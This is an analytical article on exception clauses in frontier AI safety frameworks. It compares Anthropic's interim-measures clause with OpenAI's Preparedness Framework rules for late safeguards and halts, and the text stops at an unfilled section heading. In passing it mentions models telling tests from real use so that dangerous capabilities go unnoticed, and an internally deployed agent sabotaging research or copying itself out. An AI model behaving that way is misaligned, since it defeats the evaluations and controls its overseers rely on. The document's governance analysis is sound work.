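# Exception clauses in AI safety frameworks: continuing to train or deploy when required safeguards are not ready

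## What required safeguards are and how exception clauses work

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says which protections it will have in place for which dangerous capabilities of its models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. An exception clause is any wording in such a policy that lets the developer train, store or deploy a model while the protections are not ready. It can be a single phrase or several paragraphs of conditions.

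The idea dates from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that developers state in advance which capabilities they could handle safely and when they would stop. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks along these lines. In *Silent Revision*, a study that set out to collect every public version of these frameworks, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers that had published one. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, named Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai as large developers that still had none.

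### The if-then rule

The core of a framework is a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a US think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to provide them. X is the capability threshold, Y is the set of required safeguards, and the delay is a pause. A developer can make this promise without believing that dangerous models are near, because it only has to agree on what should happen if one appeared.

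The primer gives an example of a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. According to the notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

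Nobody can directly test whether a model meets this description, because that would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon. Developers instead test models on easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly is unlikely to be much help with weapons, but a good score leaves the developer unsure whether the model is dangerous. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. A framework can also include a buffer, which requires protections once tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold.

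Thresholds vary from company to company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) presents their wording side by side. OpenAI's "High" level for biology concerns meaningful help to people with a basic technical background, measured against the tools available in 2021. G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, describes someone with only introductory biology experience and sets no such baseline. The same model might therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds that these differences make it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. This matters for exceptions because a developer that decides its model falls short of the threshold does not need one.

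The two main kinds of required safeguards are security measures and deployment safeguards. Security measures protect the weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Deployment safeguards stop users from accessing the dangerous capability. To do this, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for misuse. If the weights are stolen, these safeguards restrict only people who use the official service, because anyone with the weights can undo the refusal training and run the model without the filters.

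The rule gets its force from the pause, and commitments to pausing are uneven. In its December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. These counts show only whether a framework had any such condition. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. The textbook rule remains the right starting point because every exception departs from it, but not all the leading developers still promise to follow it.

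The companies at Seoul accepted a slightly different rule. According to the UK government's announcement, they agreed that, in the most extreme cases, they would not build or release a model if their protections could not keep a risk below their own threshold. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bases the decision on residual risk, the risk that remains after protections are applied, and does not require any particular safeguard. A company can therefore keep the pledge without one of its listed protections if other measures keep the risk low enough, but can break it with all of them in place if they do not work well enough.

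### Training, storage and deployment

A missing safeguard need not stop everything. Which activity it should stop depends on where the danger comes from.

Deployment is the easiest to reverse. A developer that withdraws a model from its public service ends the risk from outside users of that service, apart from whatever they have already learned. When a model is deployed inside the company, employees can misuse it, and a model acting as an autonomous agent could sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company's systems. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) mainly argues that testing before public release does not address these risks if staff are already using the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before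 releasing them, and that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

The risk from storing a model's weights is harder to remove. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them even if nobody is using the model, and halting further training doesn't reduce that risk. Only better security or deleting the weights can remove it.

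The two early proposals differ on what a developer must do when it lacks the required safeguards. In METR's 2023 example, a developer without adequate misuse controls must not deploy the model, even internally. A developer without adequate security must protect the existing weights as well as it can and avoid building more models with the same capability. Under the stricter Carnegie primer, a developer that cannot meet the security standard should not even store the model. Read literally, that rule is one a company could break before knowing that it applied, because the company discovers the capability by testing weights already on its servers. To address this, the primer recommends stopping further development at the first warning signs, before the model reaches the threshold, so in practice the storage rule restricts training.

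### Why safeguards can be late

Developers plan their safeguards around forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will emerge. A company that expects such a capability in two years hires security engineers and builds filters on a two-year schedule. If the capability emerges after one year, the work is only half done, even though nothing has gone wrong with the engineering.

Test results can also change. A model that seems harmless may perform much better with different prompts, extra training or access to tools, and later improvements can make a model more capable after customers have started using it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. A revised result puts the developer in a worse position than a missed forecast does, because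 the model may already be on sale and a pause would then mean withdrawing a product that people rely on.

Finally, a safeguard may prove harder to build than expected. The Carnegie primer called reliable refusal of harmful requests an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any given date. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* reported that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when allowed ten attempts. METR's 2023 post raised the possibility of capabilities so dangerous that adequate protection would need advances in basic science, in which case a framework might call for an indefinite pause. An exception that lasts until the safeguard is ready makes sense for an engineering delay of known length, but it has no foreseeable end when the safeguard depends on solving an open research problem.

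### The parts of an exception clause

A complete exception clause would have eight parts. Few rules of any kind include all eight, and the parts a clause leaves out are often the most informative thing about it.

| Part | What it settles | Likely effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event opens the exception, such as a late safeguard or an outside emergency | Any delay can serve as grounds |
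| Permitted substitute | Which protections the developer must run in the meantime | The developer may run none |
| Equivalence test | How well the substitute must protect, for instance as well as the required safeguard | A weak measure passes for a replacement |
| Approver | Who decides, and whether that person also answers for the launch | The people who want the release approve it |
| Record | What reasons and evidence the approver must put in writing | Nobody can check the judgement later |
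| Notice | Who learns of the exception, and when: the board, staff, a government, the public | Outsiders assume the required safeguards are running |
| Expiry | The date or duration after which the exception ends | A temporary arrangement becomes the normal one |
| Fallback | What must happen if the exception ends or its conditions fail, such as withdrawal of the model | The model stays in use by default |

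### Four kinds of permission

Exception clauses with similar wording can permit quite different things. Suppose a developer finishes a model and can no longer rule out, through testing, that it would help a novice make a biological weapon. At this threshold, the developer's framework requires strong security for the model's weights, which the company already has, and misuse filters that a red team (testers playing the attacker) has tried and failed to defeat. The filters need another eight weeks. Under the plain if-then rule, the company may keep the weights because its security is adequate, but it may not deploy the model until the filters pass.

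*Substitution* lets the company use compensating controls, which are different protections that it judges to protect as well as the missing one. For example, it might open the model only to a few dozen hospitals and universities whose staff it has vetted, block every question about pathogens, and have people review the logs each day. If the company judges correctly, residual risk is no higher than the framework intended, and the arrangement could in principle last for years. Equivalence is hard to judge here because the filters do not exist yet. The company cannot measure how well they work, so it has to compare its substitute with a specification, and optimism can easily lead it to judge a weaker substitute equivalent. A clause that makes the substitute face the same red team reduces that risk.

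*Tolerance* accepts less protection for a limited time. The company releases the model to all customers behind last year's weaker filters, adds extra monitoring, and commits to installing the new filters by the end of week eight. These temporary protections are interim measures, a term that Anthropic's policy also used. The company admits that risk is higher during this period and relies on the period being short. Suppose the old filters let dangerous answers through at five times the rate of the new ones. With steady use, eight weeks behind the old filters then produce as many dangerous answers as forty weeks behind the new ones. If the work slips by another eight weeks, the total equals eighty weeks' worth. A clause of this kind therefore depends mostly on its expiry and fallback. Even a strict expiry has limits, because withdrawing the model in week eight does not take back instructions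 that somebody obtained in week three.

An *emergency departure* accepts less protection to avert something worse. Suppose that in the second week a new disease starts to spread, and public health laboratories ask to use the model to help design a vaccine. The filters would block much of that work even if they were ready. The company gives the laboratories an unfiltered version, knowing that a leak or a malicious employee could do great harm. It justifies this by comparing the harm the model might do with the harm it might prevent, not by claiming equal protection or a short duration. A developer with a product to launch is poorly placed to make that comparison alone, so a narrow trigger and an independent approver matter most here. The competitor exception works the same way, but the threat is a rival's unprotected model instead of a disease.

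*Amendment* changes the rule itself. The company edits its framework so that the filters are due within ninety days of release. The model then complies on the day it goes on sale, although the old rule would have made the company wait another eight weeks. No one has to approve, record or end an exception, and the new rule also applies to every later model.

Amending a framework can be reasonable. According to the Carnegie primer, many of the evaluations and protections of 2024 might look ill-conceived within a year or two, and the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. Timing is a fair first test of a company's good faith. A change made a year before any model nears the threshold is more likely to reflect learning than one made when a finished model is waiting to be deployed.

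The record so far gives some grounds for suspicion. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of published frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64 percent of the changes that mattered on a strict reading, and 30 percent on a lenient one. They left 70 percent of weakenings unmentioned, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The 75 percent figure is probably somewhat high, because Zhu's rules count any commitment that moved in both directions as weakened. Language models also did much of the coding and all of the reliability checks, with no second human coder. Some of the evidence does not depend on coding, however. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label, without telling readers that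 the document had changed.

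## Interim measures in Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a detailed exception clause for safeguards that were not ready on time. The clause, section 6.2, first appeared in version 2.0, and Anthropic kept its wording through versions 2.1 and 2.2. It lapsed when the company replaced the whole policy with one built around published risk reports.

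Anthropic sorted its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. All of its models were at ASL-2 when section 6.2 took effect. That section covers cases where a model needs ASL-3 safeguards before they are ready.

ASL-3 consisted of a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard listed seven criteria, including a red-team test. To pass it, Anthropic had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. The company also had to fix successful attacks quickly, monitor for new ones, and cover copies of the model running on partners' platforms. The security standard required strong protection of the model's weights against criminal groups, terrorists and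 corporate spies, but not against a government program aimed specifically at Anthropic. The company expected meeting the security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Anthropic had to apply both standards to a model if it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

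Anthropic wrote the exception before it had finished the safeguards that interim measures would stand in for. According to its October 2024 plans, included in the company's running log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), its teams were still building the deployment safeguards, although many of the security measures were already in place.

### Section 6.2 step by step

The section applies in "any scenario" where Anthropic determines that a model requires ASL-3 safeguards but cannot implement them immediately. This includes a finished model awaiting release and a released model that turns out to be more capable than the company believed. Anthropic commits to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels until the ASL-3 safeguards are in place.

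Anthropic can continue to train or deploy a model before the required safeguards are ready if it uses interim measures, which must provide "the same level of assurance" as the missing standard but be faster or simpler to implement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve these measures. They then share their plan with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

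Anthropic gives three examples of interim measures for deployment. It might block the model's responses, presumably on the dangerous subject. It might send questions on that subject to a less capable model, so that a user asking about viruses gets an answer from an older model while other users get the new one. Or it might make its automated monitoring more sensitive, which flags more conversations but also causes more false alarms.

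The policy's example of an interim security measure is to store the model weights in a single-purpose, isolated network that meets the ASL-3 standard. One small network is quicker to secure than a whole company's laptops, build tools and researcher access. The measure suits a stored model much better than a deployed one, because a model that serves customers has to run on machines they can reach.

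This is substitution in the terms used earlier, though Anthropic's wording is inconsistent. Interim measures must give the same assurance as ASL-3, but the general aim is only "acceptable" risk, and the fallback starts only when interim measures cannot "adequately mitigate" the risk. A measure could therefore reduce risk to a level the company finds acceptable without matching ASL-3. The same-assurance requirement governs what the two executives may approve, so it is the natural standard to hold them to, but a company could still use the looser wording to justify weaker measures.

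Under a footnote (13 in version 2.0, 12 in later versions), Anthropic will choose, among the options that meet the safety criteria, the one that changes customers' experience least. This is a problem because judgements about which options meet the criteria can be wrong. Suppose staff judge five measures adequate but are mistaken about one. The mistake is more likely to concern a light measure than a drastic one, such as blocking every biology question, which leaves little room for error. Under the footnote, the company would choose the lightest of the five.

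If no interim measure is adequate, Anthropic must impose what it calls stronger restrictions. For a deployment problem, it withdraws the model and replaces it with one below the capability threshold, and may bring the original back once it meets the standard. For a security problem, it deletes the weights. Anthropic wrote that it "will" take these steps, but that they should rarely be necessary given the interim protections available. The section sets no deadline for deciding that interim measures have failed, and does not cover what happens to a model already on sale while staff are still looking for an interim measure.

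In the last step, Anthropic commits not to train models at least as capable as the one that needs ASL-3 security until it has implemented the security standard and established that it is sufficient. To enforce this, it compares each new model with the existing one during pretraining, the long first stage of training, and pauses training if the new model matches or exceeds it. Footnote 14 in version 2.0, numbered 13 in later versions, defines this threshold as "1x or more in Effective Compute". Effective compute is the amount of computing power a baseline method would need to reach a model's performance, so 1x means equal performance. Anthropic called the measure an open research question and said that it might replace the measure.

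Under the same footnote, training can continue if the security standard is met, even if the deployment standard is not. This is reasonable as far as it goes, because a model that nobody can use endangers outsiders mainly through theft. Anthropic's deployment standards also cover internal use by staff, with access controls and monitoring in place of the full red-team test. A company whose misuse filters are late can therefore keep building stronger models as long as its security is ready, but it has to stop if its security is late. The training step does not mention interim measures, which makes it the strictest part of the section.

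### What the section leaves out

Section 6.2 sets no time limit on interim measures, which last until the ASL-3 safeguards are in place. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic promised to revisit and re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year after first approving them, but it made no such promise about interim measures.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, no one outside the company's management had to agree to interim measures. The Board and the Trust received the plan, but section 6.2 gave them no vote on it and did not say that they must see it before the measures took effect. The policy was stricter about two other decisions. When Anthropic judged that ASL-3 safeguards were complete, the executives had to share that decision and the evidence with both bodies "before moving forward". The Board also had to approve changes to the policy, including changes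 to section 6.2.

The two approvers could also interpret the test they were applying. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive. The phrase "the same level of assurance" is open to interpretation, and both people had reason to want the model on sale.

Several general duties softened this without closing the gap:

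- Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. That notice would reveal that the model needed ASL-3, but not necessarily that it lacked it.
- It would publish summaries of its safeguards reports when it deployed a model, and would periodically release information on "implementation challenges". Neither duty names interim measures or sets a date for disclosing them.
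- About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether the company had followed its main procedures. The review excluded substantive outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that two executives had signed but not that the substitute was as good as the standard.
- Staff could report suspected breaches anonymously, and could take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the Board.

The public could have learned of an interim measure from a safeguards summary, but only if Anthropic chose to mention it there.

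### The promise in the summary

Anthropic opens the policy by describing it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. This does not conflict with section 6.2, because the commitment concerns the level of risk and does not name the ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic can keep it by using an equally good substitute for them.

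In both the summary and section 6.1, Anthropic says that it may deploy or store a model if either the model is far enough below the thresholds, or the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and the model does not need anything stronger. This conflicts with the provision for interim measures, because a model running on them meets neither criterion. Anthropic adds in the summary that it will "reduce interim risk" when it cannot implement the safeguards immediately. A reader could easily take that to mean holding the model back, since the sentence does not mention that the model may stay on sale.

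Most people seem to have remembered the policy as a simple commitment not to proceed without the required safeguards. When Anthropic announced version 2.0 in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it stressed that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without "adequate safeguards". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not implement the required protections before a model reached the next level. They add in a note that people disagree about how strong the commitment ever was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

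In Section 6.2, Anthropic committed to stop training comparable models if its security fell short, and to withdraw or delete a model if it could find no adequate substitute for a missing safeguard. These commitments were stronger than many in the industry, but a missing safeguard did not by itself prevent Anthropic from deploying a model.

### The rule of 2023

The first version of the policy was closer to the textbook rule. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them, and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an account for the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Apart from a separate clause for extreme emergencies, version 1.0 had no interim measures for unreleased models.

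Under Anthropic's policy, if a model in training triggered one of the tests and the next level's security was not ready, the company had to pause training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company could write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was in fact close to the danger level, training stayed paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company had to lock down access to the weights immediately and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them.

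The rule most similar to section 6.2 covers a model already on sale that better testing shows can pass the capability tests. Anthropic would stop selling it to new customers and examine existing uses for risks serious enough to count as a "safety emergency". Only if it found such an emergency did the policy call for minimum added safeguards and a post-mortem. Otherwise, existing customers kept the model as it was.

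This leniency rested on a safety margin in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic tested models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to set each test to trigger at one sixth of the level it considered dangerous. A model that just missed the threshold at one test might be almost four times past it by the next, which would leave a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 before the dangerous level. A deployed model that newly triggered the tests was therefore probably not yet dangerous, and Anthropic wrote that withdrawal should not be necessary in most cases.

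However, the calculation covers growth between tests, while the rule was for cases in which the tests had underestimated the model's capabilities. An error larger than the margin would use it up. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic also acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. Version 2.0 of the policy dropped the sixfold figure.

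The table sets the two rules side by side, using the eight parts of an exception clause.

| Part | Version 1.0, deployed models | Versions 2.0 to 2.2, section 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model on sale turns out to pass the warning tests | Any model needs ASL-3 safeguards that are not ready |
| Permitted substitute | Minimum added safeguards, and only in a safety emergency | Any faster or simpler measure that passes the equivalence test |
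| Equivalence test | None; the aim is "responsible continued service" | Same level of assurance as the ASL-3 standard |
| Approver | Not named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Record | Detailed post-mortem after an emergency | A plan, with no stated contents |
| Notice | Affected customers | Board and Trust |
| Expiry | None | None |
| Fallback | No automatic withdrawal | Withdraw the model, or delete its weights |

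Version 2.0 was stricter than version 1.0 about the quality of substitute safeguards and about what happens if there are none, but it was less strict about growth. Version 1.0 froze new customers as soon as the company discovered the problem, before anyone had assessed a substitute. Section 6.2 of version 2.0 makes no provision for that period.

The more important difference is when the exception applies. Version 1.0 allowed a gap in safeguards for a product that people already depended on, and Anthropic had at least tried to keep dangerous models from reaching that point. The phrase "any scenario" in version 2.0 extends the permission to a new model that Anthropic knows requires ASL-3 safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes, from the timing of tests to the definition of an ASL, but interim measures are not among them.

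### Whether the clause allowed indefinite deployment

Soon after version 2.0 came out, one reader objected that section 6.2 allowed Anthropic to deploy a model more or less indefinitely on interim measures. The reader thought the section was meant for models the company had cleared by mistake, and noted that it did not cover what to do if the ASL-3 standard turned out to be impossible to implement. They considered the new clause slightly worse than the 2023 rule, which had much the same immediate effect but at least called for a post-mortem and a change of policy.

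The main point is correct as a reading of the text. Interim measures end when the ASL-3 safeguards are in place, and the policy sets no consequence if they never are. The comparison with 2023 is less convincing, because the old rule had no expiry either and let existing customers keep a model without evidence that they were as safe as they would have been under the full standard.

Anthropic's defenders have a good argument that interim measures don't need an expiry date, because they must give the same assurance as the safeguards they replace. On this view, if a substitute meets that test, customers and the public lose nothing by relying on it for a year, or even ten, and forcing the company to stop using it would be pointless.

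Interim measures would not need an expiry date if they were equivalent to the required standard and stayed that way. But two executives judge whether they are equivalent, their company wants to sell the product, and no outsider checks the result. Equivalence also becomes harder to maintain over time, because attackers share methods and better prompts and tools can make a model more capable after release. Anthropic promised to reassess models after six months of such improvements, but that assessment covered capabilities, and section 6.2 does not require anyone to retest the interim measures. An expiry date would have been useful mainly because someone would have had to retest the measures by then.

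The equivalence test also depended on a standard that Anthropic could revise. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the threats ASL-3 was meant to address did not call for protection against such insiders. Section 6.2 did not change, but interim security measures now had to match a narrower standard.

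The criticism is much weaker for security than for deployment. A company that relies on an isolated network in place of full ASL-3 security cannot train its next comparable model, which gives a developer in a race a strong reason to finish the security work. Delaying deployment safeguards doesn't block training in this way. The company has a commercial reason to complete the required filters if the substitute bothers customers, but the footnote on customer experience steers it toward substitutes that don't, which leave it with very little reason to finish.

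A flexible clause may also make a developer more honest. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic later criticised its old policy for creating a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring very costly protections or even a pause. A company that can use interim measures instead has less reason to argue that its model falls just short. This seems a real benefit, given that so many threshold decisions rest on inconclusive tests. The arrangement doesn't have to be private or open-ended, though. An honest declaration would be almost as easy if the company announced the interim measures and reviewed them after ninety days.

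Section 6.2 covered only ASL-3. Anthropic expected more dangerous models to need ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet defined. The section did not authorize interim measures in place of those protections.

### Showing equal assurance for a safeguard that does not exist

Until the permanent filters were finished, Anthropic could compare a substitute only with the written standard. From version 2.0 of the policy onward, Anthropic based that standard mostly on results, such as withstanding a red team, and less on particular mechanisms. It could therefore apply the same test to an interim measure as to the permanent filters, with the pass mark fixed in advance.

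An interim measure that meets every ASL-3 criterion doesn't need an exception, so a company that relies on one has to explain how a measure that fails some criteria can provide the same assurance. The most sensible answer is that a substitute can protect as well as the standard without meeting all of its requirements. A company could secure one isolated network well before it had completed the audits and supply-chain checks that the full security standard calls for, or block an entire subject well before it had a filter able to tell a vaccine researcher from a weapon maker. Either measure would save time by making the model less useful, and could do so without making it less safe.

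Assurance is also a stricter standard than protection, because it refers to how confident the company is entitled to be. If a red team makes 300 independent attempts against the permanent filters and none succeeds, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attempts would get through. If the team has time for only 30 attempts on the interim measure and none succeeds, that bound rises to about 1 in 10. The two protections may be equally good, but the company has much weaker evidence for the interim one. A measure that is "faster" because the company tested it less would therefore fail the equivalence test even if it worked. The true uncertainty is greater in both cases, because real attacks are not independent and one clever method can be used many times.

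By this standard, some of Anthropic's own examples are better than others. Passing dangerous subjects to a weaker model is the easiest to defend, because the company has already tested that model and found it well below the threshold. Staff still need to check that the system reliably identifies the questions it should pass on, but they can test that in days. Blocking responses requires the same check and reduces usefulness more. More sensitive monitoring is the hardest to defend on its own, because unless it stops an answer before the user sees it, it detects misuse only after the information is out. The value of catching a weapon maker an hour later then depends on what they can do with what they have already read.

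Security is harder to test in either form. A year without a known theft is poor evidence, since a competent thief may leave no trace and no one may have made a serious attempt yet. The company can hire people to try to break in, and it can count the accounts and machines that have any route to the weights. An isolated network should have few of these, so it is a good example of a substitute that a company could argue in advance is as secure as the required measures.

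The same policy sets a stricter requirement for giving trusted users a model with reduced safeguards than for using interim measures. One of the seven deployment criteria allows Anthropic to give such a model to trusted users, such as vetted researchers, if it can "demonstrate" that alternative controls, such as vetting and log retention, provide equivalent assurance. Anthropic must also document how it meets the criterion in a safeguards report that goes to the Board and the Trust. Section 6.2 requires interim measures to provide the same assurance, but does not require anyone to document the evidence that they do.

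## Late safeguards under the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frameworks

OpenAI has no counterpart to Anthropic's section 6.2. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to release a dangerous model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company can reach that conclusion while some planned protections are still missing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this April 2025 version as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the company was applying it to new models that September.

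Under its original rule, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk after mitigation. It would deploy a model only if the rating was medium or lower, and develop it further only if the rating was high or lower. Safeguards were therefore good enough for release if they brought a high-risk model down to medium. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels. OpenAI now rates a model's capabilities as High or Critical and judges the safeguards separately, with no set rating they must reach.

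### What High and Critical require

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

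OpenAI's framework calls for strong security controls at the High capability level in all three risk categories. For biology and chemistry, it also requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against misalignment (the model taking harmful actions on its own) before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, it lists only the security controls.

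If a misuse filter for a model at OpenAI's High capability level is late, the company can't release the model but can continue research and training. The rule is less clear when security controls are late. OpenAI requires these controls while a High model is in development, but its table of requirements lists a halt to development only at the Critical level. Anthropic's rule was stricter because it barred the company from training comparable models until security was ready.

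### How OpenAI judges that safeguards are sufficient

Staff first list the ways a proposed deployment could lead to severe harm. For each, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well those safeguards work, and a pass mark. They put the results in a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the residual risk and any notable limits of the evidence.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could cause, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or, if it finds the safeguards insufficient, propose stronger ones or different deployment conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe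 risks. Anthropic similarly prefers the interim measure that customers would notice least.

If a safeguard is late, OpenAI's main way to deploy anyway is to change the deployment conditions. The framework lists three arguments that a company could make about misuse: that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted. In the earlier example, a company's filters are eight weeks late and it gives its model to a few vetted hospitals in the meantime. OpenAI would not need an exception to do this, because its Safety Advisory Group could find that restricted access sufficiently minimizes the risk.

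OpenAI's ordinary review also takes other companies' models into account, which gives it more leeway. Under a separate clause on reckless rivals, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge any lowering of the safeguards it requires. The ordinary review has no such condition, so a committee could give some weight to a competitor's badly protected model without anyone announcing it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject, and the Board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the changes, also states that leadership makes the final decisions. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, to give employees a summary on request, and to publish information about the safeguards, redacted where necessary, when it makes a major deployment of a model above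 the High capability threshold. If evidence suggests that safeguards on a released model are failing, the company will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it does not commit to withdrawing the model during the review.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the central phrase is too vague to be a standard, because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right goal at any level of danger. This criticism is fair to the phrase but less fair to the process, which requires evidence about particular safeguards. However, outsiders cannot see in advance what results the safeguards must achieve. An appendix gives examples of safeguards and tests, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. In September 2026, the company judged the safeguards on its Astra model sufficient. Its announcement,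 *Path to Astra* (2026), reported that the model had refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for an earlier model, but did not give the score Astra had needed.

### Halting development at Critical

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this wording ends the halt once the company has written the standard, even if it has not yet met it. The general rule then requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development as well as before deployment, and leadership decides whether they do.

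The rule also leaves open what happens while the company is unsure. OpenAI requires extra safeguards for any model that it forecasts will reach Critical, but it does not say whether a forecast is enough to start the halt. This question arose in practice in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. It tightened its security requirements and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, while work that met them continued.

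*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to Astra and partly to a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but not Astra. The pause shows that a large developer will delay its research when its protections fall behind. It is weaker evidence for the framework's halt rule, because OpenAI decided separately for each workload whether it could continue.

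In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical. In the September announcement, OpenAI set out what safeguards at that level must achieve, such as robustly preventing attackers from using the model to break into hardened systems, and judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Because OpenAI published the standard and its judgment together, outsiders had no chance to object to the standard before it was applied.

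Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed firmer rules for training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that an aspiration for now. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team must write a dissenting assessment, and the team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

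These provisions would fix two weaknesses of the 2025 framework. A single reviewer could stop a run, whereas the 2025 framework lets leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Training would also stop by default if an alert went unanswered. However, the reviewers would all be OpenAI executives, and the company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

### The 2026 Frontier Governance Framework

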